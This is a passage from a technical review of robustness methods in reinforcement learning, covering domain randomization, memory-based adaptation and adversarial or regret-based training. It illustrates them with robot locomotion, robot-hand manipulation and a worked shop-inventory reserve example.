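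Finally, to check for hedging, the tester would train a separate specialist for each setting. The tester would then calculate the regret of the randomized and unrandomized policies by subtracting each one's reward from the specialist's, on the normal robot and on the altered ones.

### Speed and margins in newer robots

Recent papers usually take for granted that randomized policies give up some performance. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) write in their review of the field, *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, that randomized policies are resilient but not optimal, because they learn an average solution that doesn't fit any particular robot. According to *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025), randomization often sacrifices agility. Byrd, Crandell and colleagues (2025), in *PrivilegedDreamer*,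 describe the policies as overly conservative when the range of conditions is wide. These are reasonable summaries of engineers' experience, but they don't show what the policies gained in return for the lost agility.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest example of a cautious habit, in a two-legged robot weighing about 19 kg. One policy trained with loads of up to 3 kg, and another with loads of up to 20 kg and much more slippery floors. In simulation with a 15 kg load, the first usually fell over backward. The second walked in a deep crouch, "on its knees", which lowered its center of mass. The second policy also crouched in the slippery-floor test, so the posture doesn't seem to have been a reaction to the heavy load.

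The crouch may well be slack, since a low center of mass helps against many disturbances and is already in place when they occur. The reward also penalized crouching only lightly. The policy loses 0.04 points per step when its body is 20 cm below the target height, and another 0.25 for each body part other than the feet that touches the ground, but it earns up to 1.5 for matching the commanded forward and sideways speed. Because the task required upright walking, Dai and colleagues scored every run of the crouching policy as a failure and left out its speed error, torque and power, so these measurements are missing for the policy most likely to have slack.

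Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, trained policies for TOCABI, a full-size humanoid that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. They compared three widths of randomization, varying the mass of each body part by 20%, 40% or 60% and widening the ranges of other parameters to match. In a second simulator with normal settings, the typical error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s for the narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s for the middle ones and 0.27 m/s for the wide ones. Moving from narrow to middle ranges improved ordinary performance, probably because even a "normal" second simulator differs from the first. Performance worsened only when the ranges went beyond the middle setting.

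Cha and colleagues also varied the simulation by adding forces to the robots' joints instead of randomly drawing masses and frictions. A small neural network computed these forces, and its weights were redrawn at random for each episode. Half of the simulated robots trained without the forces. The table shows the average speed of each kind of policy in simulation when commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s.

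| Test condition | Ordinary randomization (m/s) | Random joint forces (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal joints | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Joint damping and friction at the top of the trained range | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Springs added to the joints, absent from training | 0.00 | 0.36 |

A hedge has to do better in at least some conditions, but the slower policy did worse in all three. At least in this comparison, its low speed was poor performance rather than a trade for more margin. On the real robot in the laboratory, the two kinds of policy followed commands about equally well. With heavier feet, extra batteries and a soft gym mat, all three policies trained with ordinary randomization fell, while all three trained with random joint forces kept walking. The trade-off between speed and robustness depends on what the designer varies as well as how widely, and a better choice can improve both.

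Two other robots show how hard it is to draw conclusions from speed in simulation. In *No Eyes, No Problem* (2026), a robot hand rotates two balls in its palm. The policy trained without the added randomization was the best in simulation, at close to one rotation per second, and the worst on the real hand. The policy trained with randomization moved more smoothly, but the randomization also limited how fast the commanded joint positions could change, so some of the smoothness came directly from the simulator. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), by contrast, policies trained without randomization were slightly slower in simulation than those trained with it, so randomization doesn't always slow a policy down, even in simulation, where we would most expect it to.

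### Hard to learn or worth the price?

A wide randomization range can lower performance without any hedging, because it makes the task harder to learn. Tiboni and colleagues separated the two effects with a method that starts from a narrow range and widens it only while the policy succeeds often enough, which in their experiments meant at least half the time. On simulated benchmark tasks, this method beat training on the full range from the start, even when it ended up with the full range itself. Both methods then have the same objective and the same best policy, so the gap between them comes from the training process rather than from hedging.

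The difference was very large when a robot arm had to push a box with an unknown center of mass, in a task with 17 randomized parameters. In 30 trials on the real arm, policies trained without randomization succeeded 13% of the time, those trained on the gradually widened range succeeded 60% of the time, and those trained on the fixed wide range never succeeded. All ten policies trained on the fixed range failed to learn any useful behavior, even a conservative one.

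An earlier comparison has the same problem. In *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019) trained a separate policy for each point on a grid of simulator settings, then a single policy on the whole grid. The single policy did worse, but harder training is a more likely explanation than compromise, because the policy received the settings as an input and could in principle have acted differently in each simulator.

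Tiboni and colleagues also found a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness. For a simulated hopping robot, they set the success threshold at a reward of 1,800, 1,600 or 1,400 points. With a lower threshold, the range of training conditions grew wider and the typical reward fell about as far as the threshold allowed, so the designer could decide in advance how much ordinary performance to give up. The experiment doesn't show what form the extra robustness took. Some of it may have been adaptation, since these policies had a memory of recent steps.

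### Choosing the ranges

Most current advice is to measure the robot first and randomize only what remains uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, recommends this for tasks that need precision, and also recommends using plausible combinations of parameters and testing on both the normal robot and settings held back from training. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) also supports measuring first, because narrower ranges make policies less conservative. According to *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026), heavy randomization may do worse than mild randomization, and no range is guaranteed to include the real robot.

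Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, took this furthest. They hung each robot in the air, moved its legs for 20 to 60 seconds per recording, and searched for the joint friction, damping, inertia and delay that best reproduced the motion in simulation. They then trained without randomizing the robot's own dynamics, although they still varied pushes, ground friction and terrain. The policies worked on three main robots and ten others, and the four-legged ANYmal used 32% less energy per metre than with the best earlier methods. Some of that gain came from a new reward for saving energy, so the 32% doesn't isolate the effect of removing randomization.

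Accurate measurement improves ordinary performance but removes the reason to hedge against conditions that were absent during the measurement. In Dai and colleagues' tests on a real two-legged robot, the policy trained with loads of up to 3 kg failed all five trials with a 15 kg load. They then collected about half an hour of data under the new conditions and retrained the policy, after which the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on an oiled floor. Retraining helps only when the new load is known in advance and there is time to gather data.

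Training a policy on a wrong measurement can be worse than training it on a wide range of values. In simulation on a slippery floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25, the fitting method that Dai and colleagues used for comparison estimated 0.89. The policy trained on that estimate failed in every run, while the policy trained on the narrow range, without any data from the slippery floor, succeeded in about half of its runs.

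## Does a policy that can adapt still keep a reserve?

A policy that remembers what it has observed can often work out which environment it is in and drop protection it doesn't need there. In theory, it should keep a reserve only against changes that could do harm before it can respond. Experiments on robots show that such policies adapt quickly, sometimes in less than half a second, but few of these experiments measured whether the robots already had a reserve before conditions changed.

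### Generalization as hidden information

An environment is partially observable when the policy's current observation leaves out something that affects the best action. A shop that sees its stock and open orders but not its supplier's finances is in a partially observable environment. Engineers using domain randomization create partial observability on purpose when they hide the friction or the load from the policy.

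Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that every unfamiliar environment has hidden information in this sense, even if the policy can see everything in it. Training covers a limited number of environments, and many possible worlds may fit all of them. The policy that does best on average in a new environment is the one that would do best if the computer picked one of those worlds at random without revealing which. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable decision problem in which the missing information comes from limited training.

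In their example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, or it can look through every window, which works 95% of the time. The map is always better in the training zoos, because the robot has learned to read those maps perfectly. In a new zoo, it may misread the map more than 5% of the time, which makes the windows the better choice. Ordinary training doesn't teach the robot to look through the windows, because that is never the best choice in the training zoos. Similarly, ordinary training doesn't teach a policy to keep slack if nothing goes wrong during training.

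They also tested the idea on pictures of clothing. The policy guessed what each picture showed, lost a point for every wrong guess, and kept guessing until it was right or the episode ended. A standard algorithm learned one fixed answer per picture, so on a new picture it was either right at once or repeated the same mistake until the episode ended. A version that ruled out its wrong guesses did just as well on the training pictures and better on new ones. The best policy for a problem with hidden information generally needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which world the policy is in.

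Memory can also make a hedge unnecessary. In a small example from the same paper, there are two equally likely worlds and three actions. Staying put always earns 0. One switch earns 1 in world A and loses 2 in world B, and the other does the reverse. Without memory, either switch loses 0.5 per step on average, so the best policy is to hedge by staying put, even though that is not the best action in either world. A policy that remembers its rewards can try one switch, see the result, and use the correct switch from then on. It expects to lose 0.5 on the first step and earn 1 on every later step, so its expected total is positive after two steps.

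The argument depends on having the right set of possible environments and the right probabilities for them. If the real environment isn't in the set, a policy that is optimal on average across the set isn't guaranteed to do well there, so the theory doesn't cover unmodeled shocks.

### When the reserve still pays

Suppose a shop pays 1 a day to hold a reserve. If its supplier fails and it has no reserve, it loses 10 a day for the 5 days it takes to restock from somewhere else, or 50 in total. The reserve covers all 5 days.

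Suppose also that each supplier is either good or bad for a whole 100-day episode. Good suppliers never fail, while bad ones fail often, starting within the first 5 days. A policy without memory can't tell them apart, so it can protect against the bad ones only by holding the reserve every day, at a cost of 100 per episode. A policy with memory can hold the reserve for 5 days, at a cost of 5, and drop it if nothing has failed, which saves 95 when the supplier is good. Even those first 5 days are worth covering only if more than 10% of suppliers are bad, because holding the reserve costs 5 and a failure without it costs 50.

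Suppose instead that any supplier can fail without warning on any day with probability q, so a clean record doesn't help predict whether it will fail tomorrow. Going without a reserve costs an average of about 50q per day, compared with 1 for holding it. The reserve is therefore worth holding only if q is above 2%. At 1%, the supplier fails about once per episode, and the best policy still holds no reserve, because the reserve would cost 100 over the episode and the failure costs 50.

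As with the express supplier, a faster response weakens the case for a reserve. If the shop could restock in one day, a failure would cost only 10, so a standby contract at a fixed price of 1 a day would be worth buying only if q were above 10%. If the reserve is stock, and storage costs fall in proportion to the amount stored, the threshold stays at 2% but the shop needs only a fifth of the stock. If suppliers always start delivering late at least 5 days before they fail, a policy that notices can restock in time and doesn't need a standing reserve, however common failures are.

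Variation between episodes therefore favors identifying the environment, while sudden changes within an episode favor keeping a reserve if they come faster than the policy can respond and are frequent and damaging enough to justify it. This means that adding memory to a policy can reduce its slack. Without memory, a policy may keep its reserve all year because it can't recognize a good supplier. If it has memory and is trained on suppliers that never change, it learns to drop the reserve once a supplier looks reliable, which scores better in the simulator but loses 50 when a supplier with a clean record goes bankrupt.

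### A robot arm and a robot hand

Peng and colleagues' experiments with a puck-pushing arm show how useful identification can be. Their network with memory could infer the parameters that stayed fixed for a whole episode, and it succeeded in 89% of trials on the real robot. The memoryless network succeeded in 67%, or 70% when it was given a list of the last eight observations and actions. Memory's advantage was much smaller in simulation, where the success rates were 91% with memory, 83% without it and 87% with the list. Memory seems to have mattered more on the real arm, which moved quite differently from the simulated one, although there were few real trials.

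They also retrained the policy with one source of variation removed at a time:

| What the simulator held fixed or left out | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% |
| Mass of the arm's segments | 64% |
| Friction of the puck | 48% |
| Time between actions | 29% |
| Sensor noise | 25% |

The two largest drops came from timing and sensor noise, which changed at every step. A policy can't identify these values in advance and has to tolerate their whole range, so the result fits the shop example. But the real arm also had delays and imperfect sensors, and Peng and colleagues take the drops as a sign that coping with those was important. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

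At OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a five-fingered hand on a much wider range of simulators. Their algorithm chose the ranges automatically, as Tiboni and colleagues' method later did:

1. Training starts in a single simulator that engineers have matched to the real hand.
2. The algorithm picks one parameter, such as the size of the cube, sets it to the edge of its current range, and draws the others at random.
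3. It averages the policy's score over a number of such episodes.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves that edge outward. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the edge inward.

They expected that once the ranges became too wide for the network to memorize a solution for each simulator, it would have to learn to identify which simulator it was in. On the real hand, a full scramble of the cube took 43 moves. The best policy averaged 26.8 successful moves over ten trials, completing half the scramble in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%. A policy trained on ranges set by hand averaged 1.8. Much of this difference came from longer, larger-scale training, since the automatic method averaged only 3.8 when it trained for two weeks, as the hand-set policy had.

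The policy learned within an episode. In 10,000 simulated trials, the time it took to flip the cube fell from about 5.6 seconds on the first flip to about 4 seconds on later flips. After a few seconds, a separate small network could predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with more than 80% accuracy. For the cube's mass, which matters less for the task, its accuracy was only 50% to 60%. In a simpler task of turning a block, training with more variation between episodes raised the accuracy for size from 68% to 83%.

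Akkaya and colleagues then disturbed the simulated hand after the tenth and thirtieth flips. When they erased the policy's memory, the next flip took longer, but the hand still almost never failed. They attribute the low failure rate to the cube already resting well in the hand. That position is the closest thing to a reserve in the study, because it existed before the disturbance and didn't depend on the policy's memory.

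When they kept the memory but drew new physics, the hand failed more often, probably because it kept acting in ways that suited the old physics. The new physics may also have been harder on average, since a hand that gets through ten flips is more likely to have been given easy physics. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the hand never quite caught up with one whose joint had been broken from the start. They suggest that the memory may have "locked-in" some information, or that the hand with the joint broken from the start had ten more flips to learn. If the memory does become less adjustable, a long period without changes would make the policy slower to respond to one.

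They also disturbed the real hand in ways absent from training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips under each condition, but they recorded no success rates, so we can't tell how much its performance dropped.

### Walking robots that adapt in half a second

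*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduces rapid motor adaptation, a method for a 12 kg four-legged robot. Training has two stages. In the first, the walking policy receives the true conditions, including friction, load and motor strength, as a compressed summary of eight numbers. In the second, a separate network learns to estimate this summary from the last half second of the robot's movements. The real robot has no access to the true conditions, so its policy uses the estimate instead.

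Unlike most randomization, this training also changed conditions during an episode, on average every 2.5 seconds. In simulated tests with a change about once a second, the adaptive policy succeeded in 73.5% of runs. A policy trained with ordinary randomization succeeded in 62.4%, and one that received the true conditions directly succeeded in 76.2%. Kumar and colleagues call the randomized policy "very conservative", but it fell sooner on average, covered less distance, and used 5.5% more torque than the adaptive policy. At least in this test, identifying the conditions worked better than using one compromise for all of them, even though they kept changing.

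The two-stage design may also weaken the incentive to keep a margin. While the walking policy is learning, it receives the new friction value as soon as the friction changes, so the reward never penalizes it for acting on an outdated estimate. The second stage trains only the estimator. In the shop, this would be like training with instant notice of every supplier failure but hearing about failures late in practice. Some incentive remains, because a robot can't immediately move a foot that is already on slippery ground. The lag seems to have hurt performance little in these tests, as the adaptive policy came within 3 percentage points of the one that knew the true conditions.

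Kumar and colleagues tested the real robot on a plastic sheet covered with oil, and it crossed in 90% of runs. In the run they describe in detail, the robot slipped before the estimate changed and the knee began to use more torque. Either a margin or a quick correction could have kept it upright during the slip. Sudden drops on stairs or rocks still sometimes made it fall. They propose adding vision, which would give the robot earlier warning rather than a larger margin.

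More recent systems make the identification faster or more accurate. Byrd and colleagues built a policy whose estimates came within 5% of the true value in a few steps. Its average reward on five simulated tasks was 669, compared with 369 for rapid motor adaptation, though they suspect that the older method needed more training than they allowed. In one task, an arm has to move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right. No cautious compromise does well there, so the policy has to find out the mass.

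Any estimator needs time to notice a change. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, estimate a robot's load and the range of its joints from the last 20 control steps. When either changes abruptly in simulation, the estimate is correct again within 0.4 seconds. At 50 steps per second, the 20-step history also covers 0.4 seconds, so the delay is probably the time old observations take to drop out. Estimates were most accurate with a history of about 50 steps, but old observations would then take a full second to drop out after each change. *LLA-MPPI* (2026), which describes a controller that compares the robot's movements with several simulated models, notes the same trade-off between measurement error and outdated data. Until the estimate is correct again, the robot depends on the margin it already has and on how well its existing reactions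 suit the new conditions.

Both systems handled severe damage on real robots. Li and colleagues' robot kept walking with a fully locked leg or a 5 kg load, while policies that didn't adapt failed. The robot in *LLA-MPPI* kept its balance and reached its goal after losing the use of a rear leg, but it fell immediately when the same controller had only a model of the intact robot. However, its designers had anticipated this failure and given the controller a separate model for the loss of each leg.

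*CARO* (2026) includes a test that could also reveal a reserve. Simulated robots walk at 0.8 meters per second, and after three seconds their torso mass instantly doubles from 5.6 to 11.2 kg. The paper compares how the policies respond after the change. To look for a reserve, a tester would measure the robots just before the change and compare policies trained with constant loads to policies trained with sudden ones.

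A policy can also adapt by failing. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a policy on randomly generated robots and kept its memory running after a fall, so one episode could include several attempts. On ten simulated robots it had not trained on, the policy averaged 0.96 out of 1, and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for policies trained on each specific robot. It also learned to walk on three legs after one knee locked, which had never happened in training. In hard cases it fell on early attempts and did better on later ones. This is a good approach for a robot that can get up again, but retries also reduce the penalty for the first failure in training. For a power grid or a shop, where the first failure may do most of the damage, a designer who wants a reserve would have to penalize that failure heavily in the simulator too.

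## Does training against an adversary produce reserves?

Training against an adversary can make a policy hold a reserve, but only if the reserve would reduce the losses the adversary is rewarded for. If the adversary is rewarded whenever profit falls, a shop's policy can learn to hold less stock than it would under ordinary training. The approach is still attractive for rare shocks, because the designer only has to decide which shocks are possible, and the adversary makes the harmful ones common in training.

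### The policy against its worst case

Ordinary training maximizes average reward over settings drawn from a fixed distribution. Worst-case training replaces the average with a minimum:

max over π of [ min over ξ in U of R(π, ξ) ].

Here R(π, ξ) is again the expected total reward of policy π under settings ξ. The uncertainty set U contains every setting the adversary may choose.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treats this as a game between two players. A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step decisions. It has states (such as stock levels), actions (such as order sizes), and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. In the robust version, the adversary picks those probabilities from U. The solution method repeats four steps:

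1. Start with an estimate of each state's value, meaning the total future reward from that state.
2. For each state and action, find the allowed probabilities that give the lowest expected reward from there on.
3. In each state, choose the action for which this lowest figure is highest.
4. Use the result as the new value of the state, and repeat until the values stop changing.

In the shop example, a reserve costs 1 a day, and a supplier failure without one costs 50. The daily chance of failure might be anywhere between 0.5% and 2.5%. At the midpoint of 1.5%, going without a reserve costs an average of 0.75 a day, less than the reserve costs, so a policy trained for the average holds none. The adversary sets the chance to 2.5%, which raises the average to 1.25, so the best policy then holds the reserve every day.

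The method relies on an assumption called rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the worst probabilities separately for each state, or for each state and action. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), no other kind of uncertainty set works with this method in general. But the assumption can make the adversary stronger than any real hazard. Suppose one of a shop's two suppliers is unreliable, and the shop doesn't know which. A rectangular adversary can make each supplier unreliable whenever the shop orders from it, so the policy guards against both being unreliable, which can't happen. Grand-Clément also covers more limited adversaries, including "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which cap the number of states where the probabilities can differ from their normal values.

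### Training the adversary as well

A robot has too many possible states for this calculation. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) instead trained the adversary described earlier, a second network that applies forces to the robot to lower its score. The robot's policy and the adversary both start with random weights. The policy trains for several rounds while the adversary stays fixed, then the adversary trains while the policy stays fixed, and the two alternate until training settles.

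The method treats errors in the simulator as extra forces. For example, a floor with more friction than expected acts like a force against the robot's foot. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the adversary learned to push a tilted pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole up.

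Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with an adversary and 50 without on each of five simulated tasks. With no disturbance, the best adversary-trained policy outscored the best ordinary one on a two-legged walking task (5,854 to 5,418) and a running task (5,444 to 5,093). The two tied on the pole task, and the adversary-trained policy scored about 1% lower on hopping and swimming. The adversary-trained policies also did better when tests changed the robot's mass or the friction, which training had kept constant.

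This is good evidence of robustness but weak evidence of slack. A hedge normally lowers reward in ordinary conditions, and here reward fell by at most about 1%. The adversary may instead have made training work better. The experiments measured only rewards, so we can't tell whether the robots held a reserve before each push.

Training can fail if the adversary is too strong. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a hopping robot against an adversary that pushed it, and raised the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 training rounds. At full strength, the adversary made the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero for the rest of training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) lists other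 known weaknesses of adversarial training, including instability even in simple linear-quadratic problems. Designers can also use several adversaries at once, or an adversary that disconnects lines in a simulated power grid.

### Low profit or high regret?

Suppose a shop buys units at 0.1 each, sells them at 1, and can't keep leftovers. Demand D can be anywhere from 60 to 140, and nobody knows how likely each value is. If the shop orders Q units, its profit is min(Q, D) − 0.1Q.

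Suppose the adversary gains when profit is low. For any order Q of at least 60, the worst demand is 60, which leaves a profit of 60 − 0.1Q. Each unit ordered beyond 60 lowers this profit by 0.1. Below 60, every unit sells and adds 0.9. The best order is therefore 60, which guarantees a profit of 54. The shop orders 40 units less than the middle of the range, even though a missed sale costs nine times as much as a leftover unit.

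Now suppose the adversary gains when regret is high. A shop that knew demand in advance would order D and earn 0.9D. Regret is therefore 0.9(D − Q) when the order is too small and 0.1(Q − D) when it is too large. The adversary will pick either 140 or 60, whichever gives more regret. Ordering more reduces the regret at 140 and raises it at 60, so the largest regret is smallest where the two are equal:

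0.9(140 − Q) = 0.1(Q − 60)

Q = 0.9 × 140 + 0.1 × 60 = 132.

| Order | Profit if demand is 60 | Profit if demand is 140 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 54 | 54 | 72 |
| 132 | 46.8 | 118.8 | 7.2 |

The shop now orders 132 units, 32 more than the middle of the range. Plain randomization would give the same result if every demand from 60 to 140 were equally likely, since 132 is then the 90th percentile. If the designer's distribution makes high demand rare, a shop trained with plain randomization orders less, while one trained against the regret adversary still orders 132.

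An adversary that only tries to lower profit is sometimes enough to produce reserves. Suppose each missing unit does damage of s beyond the lost sale, as when a hospital runs out of a drug. High demand can then hurt profit too, and the order with the best worst-case profit is (60 + 140s)/(1 + s), which is 100 when s is 1 and 120 when s is 3. The result also depends on what the adversary can attack, because extra stock helps against spoiled deliveries but increases the loss from low demand. If demand is always 100 but the adversary can spoil up to a fifth of each delivery, the best worst-case order is 125, which leaves 25 spare units in a week when nothing spoils.

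### When the shop knows the mean and variance

In 1958 Herbert Scarf solved a version in which the shop knows the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand but not its distribution. The adversary picks whichever distribution with those values gives the lowest expected profit. With a price of 1 and a unit cost of c, Du, Han and Zuluaga (2012), in *A distribution-free risk-reward newsvendor model*, state a rule equivalent to

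Q = μ + σ(1 − 2c) / (2√(c(1 − c))), if c(1 + σ²/μ²) is at most 1,

and an order of zero otherwise. For a mean of 100, the rule compares with the best orders for normal demand as follows:

| Unit cost | Standard deviation | Best order for normal demand | Scarf's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 126 | 127 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 151 | 153 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 74 | 73 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 49 | 0 |

When the margin is high, the shop holds a reserve even though the adversary gains when the shop's profit is low. Here the adversary can't set demand to its minimum every week, because it has to balance low demand with high demand to keep the mean at 100.

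The zero in the last row comes from the thin margin. With a standard deviation of 40, the adversary can set demand to 0 in about 14% of weeks and 116 in the others, so any unit the shop orders has at most an 86% chance of selling. At a cost of 0.9, a unit needs a 90% chance of selling to break even, so any order loses money on average.

More caution can also shrink a reserve. Du and colleagues extend the rule to a shop that maximizes its expected profit minus a multiple of the profit's standard deviation. With a unit cost of 0.1, a standard deviation of 20 and a multiple of 1, the reserve falls from 27 units to 14, because larger orders make profit more variable.

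Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, call Scarf's rule "quite pessimistic" and expect minimizing regret to be less conservative. In one of their examples, with mean demand of 900, Scarf's rule gives an order of 915 units, minimizing the largest regret gives 912, and minimizing the largest ratio of actual to best possible cost gives 910. All three orders are near the mean because the costs of shortage and surplus are fairly close. The choice between profit and regret matters much more when the shop knows only the range of demand.

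### Choosing environments by regret

Calculating regret requires the best possible score in each environment, which is easy to find for the shop but rarely for a robot. Dennis and colleagues estimate it by training a rival policy. Their method, called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), works as follows in a maze:

1. An adversary network places the walls, the goal and the starting point.
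2. The policy and its rival each try the maze several times.
3. The estimated regret is the rival's best score minus the policy's average score.
4. Training updates the adversary and the rival to increase this regret, and the policy to reduce it.

If no path leads to the goal, the policy and the rival both score zero, so regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing from building an unwinnable maze. An adversary rewarded for low scores has an incentive to build unwinnable mazes, because they guarantee the lowest score. PAIRED also tends to start with easy mazes. Faster solutions earn more, so regret is highest in the easiest maze that the rival can solve and the policy can't. As the policy improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes.

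Dennis and colleagues prove that the policy minimizes its largest regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which neither side can do better. They use two small games to show why this objective may be preferable to maximizing the worst score. In one game, a policy that does nothing scores 0 in both environments, while a policy that attempts the task scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximizing the worst score selects the policy that does nothing, while minimizing regret selects the one that attempts the task, because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for doing nothing.

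The other game has five environments. A steady policy scores 75 in all of them, while each of five risky policies scores 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, with each failing in a different environment. If the environments are equally likely, training on the average score selects a risky policy, with a mean of 80. Minimizing the largest regret selects the steady policy, whose largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each risky policy. The steady policy is a hedge because, compared with any risky policy, it gives up 25 points in four environments to gain 75 in the fifth. Maximizing the worst score would also select it in this game.

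In mazes that people designed for testing, policies trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a second difficult maze in 18%. Policies trained against an adversary rewarded when they scored low solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and policies trained with plain randomization solved neither. PAIRED taught better navigation, but a reserve is of little use in a maze.

### Does regret beat plain randomization?

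Later methods mostly dropped the network that builds environments. They generate environments at random, estimate the policy's regret in each, and keep training on those with the highest estimates. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested such methods on simulated wheeled robots that navigate around obstacles using a laser distance sensor. With four robots moving at once, the regret-based methods did no better than plain randomization.

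The problem was that the regret estimates rose with the policy's success rate instead of its regret, so the policy kept practicing on environments it could already solve. On average, it already solved the stored environments 84% to 97% of the time. When Rutherford and colleagues used a score close to true regret in the single-robot version and excluded unsolvable environments, the results were much better. The regret objective therefore seems sound, but researchers are still working on how to estimate regret, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

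Rutherford and colleagues propose choosing training environments by "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate. This score is highest when the policy succeeds half the time. They tested each policy on 10,000 random solvable environments, then ran it again on the ones where it did worst. In the single-robot task, all methods had similar average success, but policies trained on environments chosen by learnability did better in their worst environments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) later used the same score.

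Learnability could be a poor guide for teaching reserves. A shop with no spare stock fails in every port closure, so p and the learnability score are both 0, just as they are for an impossible environment. Training would then leave out port closures unless random variation in the shop's orders sometimes left enough stock to survive one. True regret would be high, because a shop with a reserve could have survived.

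Regret-based training has a clearer advantage when important situations are rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that always went there did well in most training mazes. They varied the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the mouse on mazes where it was elsewhere.

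With plain randomization, the mouse did not learn to go to the cheese until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. The strongest method, which could edit mazes and calculate the best possible score exactly, was robust at every share above zero in all three tasks. In another task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the same editing method did worse than plain randomization when it had to estimate the best score from past attempts. It underestimated the regret in the rare mazes because high scores there were hard to reach by chance.

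Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain the difference with two theorems. If a situation's share of training is smaller than the error that training tolerates, a policy can ignore it and still count as nearly optimal. A policy that nearly minimizes its largest regret has to do nearly as well as possible in every environment the adversary can choose. The theorems assume the policy can tell which environment it is in, so it doesn't have to compromise between them.

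When a shock is rare, a reserve may not be worth keeping, even for a perfect optimizer. The mouse experiment suggests that ordinary training may also fail to produce a reserve that is worth keeping, because leaving it out barely lowers the average score.

But minimizing the largest regret can leave other risks unaddressed. Suppose a shop has an unavoidable regret of 7.2 on one product and an avoidable regret of 5 on another. The adversary keeps choosing the first product, so training doesn't push the policy to improve on the second. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls this regret stagnation. Its solution is to preserve the policy's behavior in the worst environments and then minimize the largest regret in the rest.

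### Does worst-case training lead to paralysis?

A common objection to worst-case training is that it makes the policy too cautious to do its job. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show this in a small grid with one rewarding goal and several squares that end the run with a penalty. Under a strong adversary, the policy trained with the standard robust method avoids the path to the goal. This policy is cautious but has no useful slack, because it no longer attempts the task that a margin would protect.

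Their solution is to limit the adversary so that the policy can always obtain a share α of the gap between the best score in normal conditions and the best score under the strongest attack. With α at 0.3, the policy goes to the goal again. The limit also determines roughly when the policy hedges. It switches to a safer action when the worst-case gain is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in normal conditions. At 0.3, it gives up 1 point of normal reward for any worst-case gain above about 0.43.

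In tests with neural networks, intermediate values of α kept normal performance high and made policies robust to a wide range of attack strengths. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) deals with a similar problem, in which the adversary can choose conditions harder than any the policy will actually face.

Curing paralysis doesn't necessarily create a reserve. Suppose the shop whose demand ranges from 60 to 140 has a normal demand of 100, and its objective gives normal profit a weight of 0.3 and worst-case profit a weight of 0.7. The best order rises from 60 to 100 but no further, because any stock beyond 100 would go unsold both at normal demand and in the worst case, a demand of 60. The shop still has no spare stock for a demand of 140.

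Training to minimize the largest regret fixes this but can be too cautious in another way. Suppose the shop's demand is 100 in 98% of weeks and 200 in the other 2%, with the same price of 1 and unit cost of 0.1. If trained on average profit, the shop orders 100 units and loses an average of 1.8 a week compared with a shop that knows demand in advance. If trained to minimize the largest regret, it orders 190 and loses 9 every week, five times as much on average, but its loss in a surge week falls from 90 to 9. That may be a good trade if one bad week could bankrupt the shop, but otherwise the protection is expensive.

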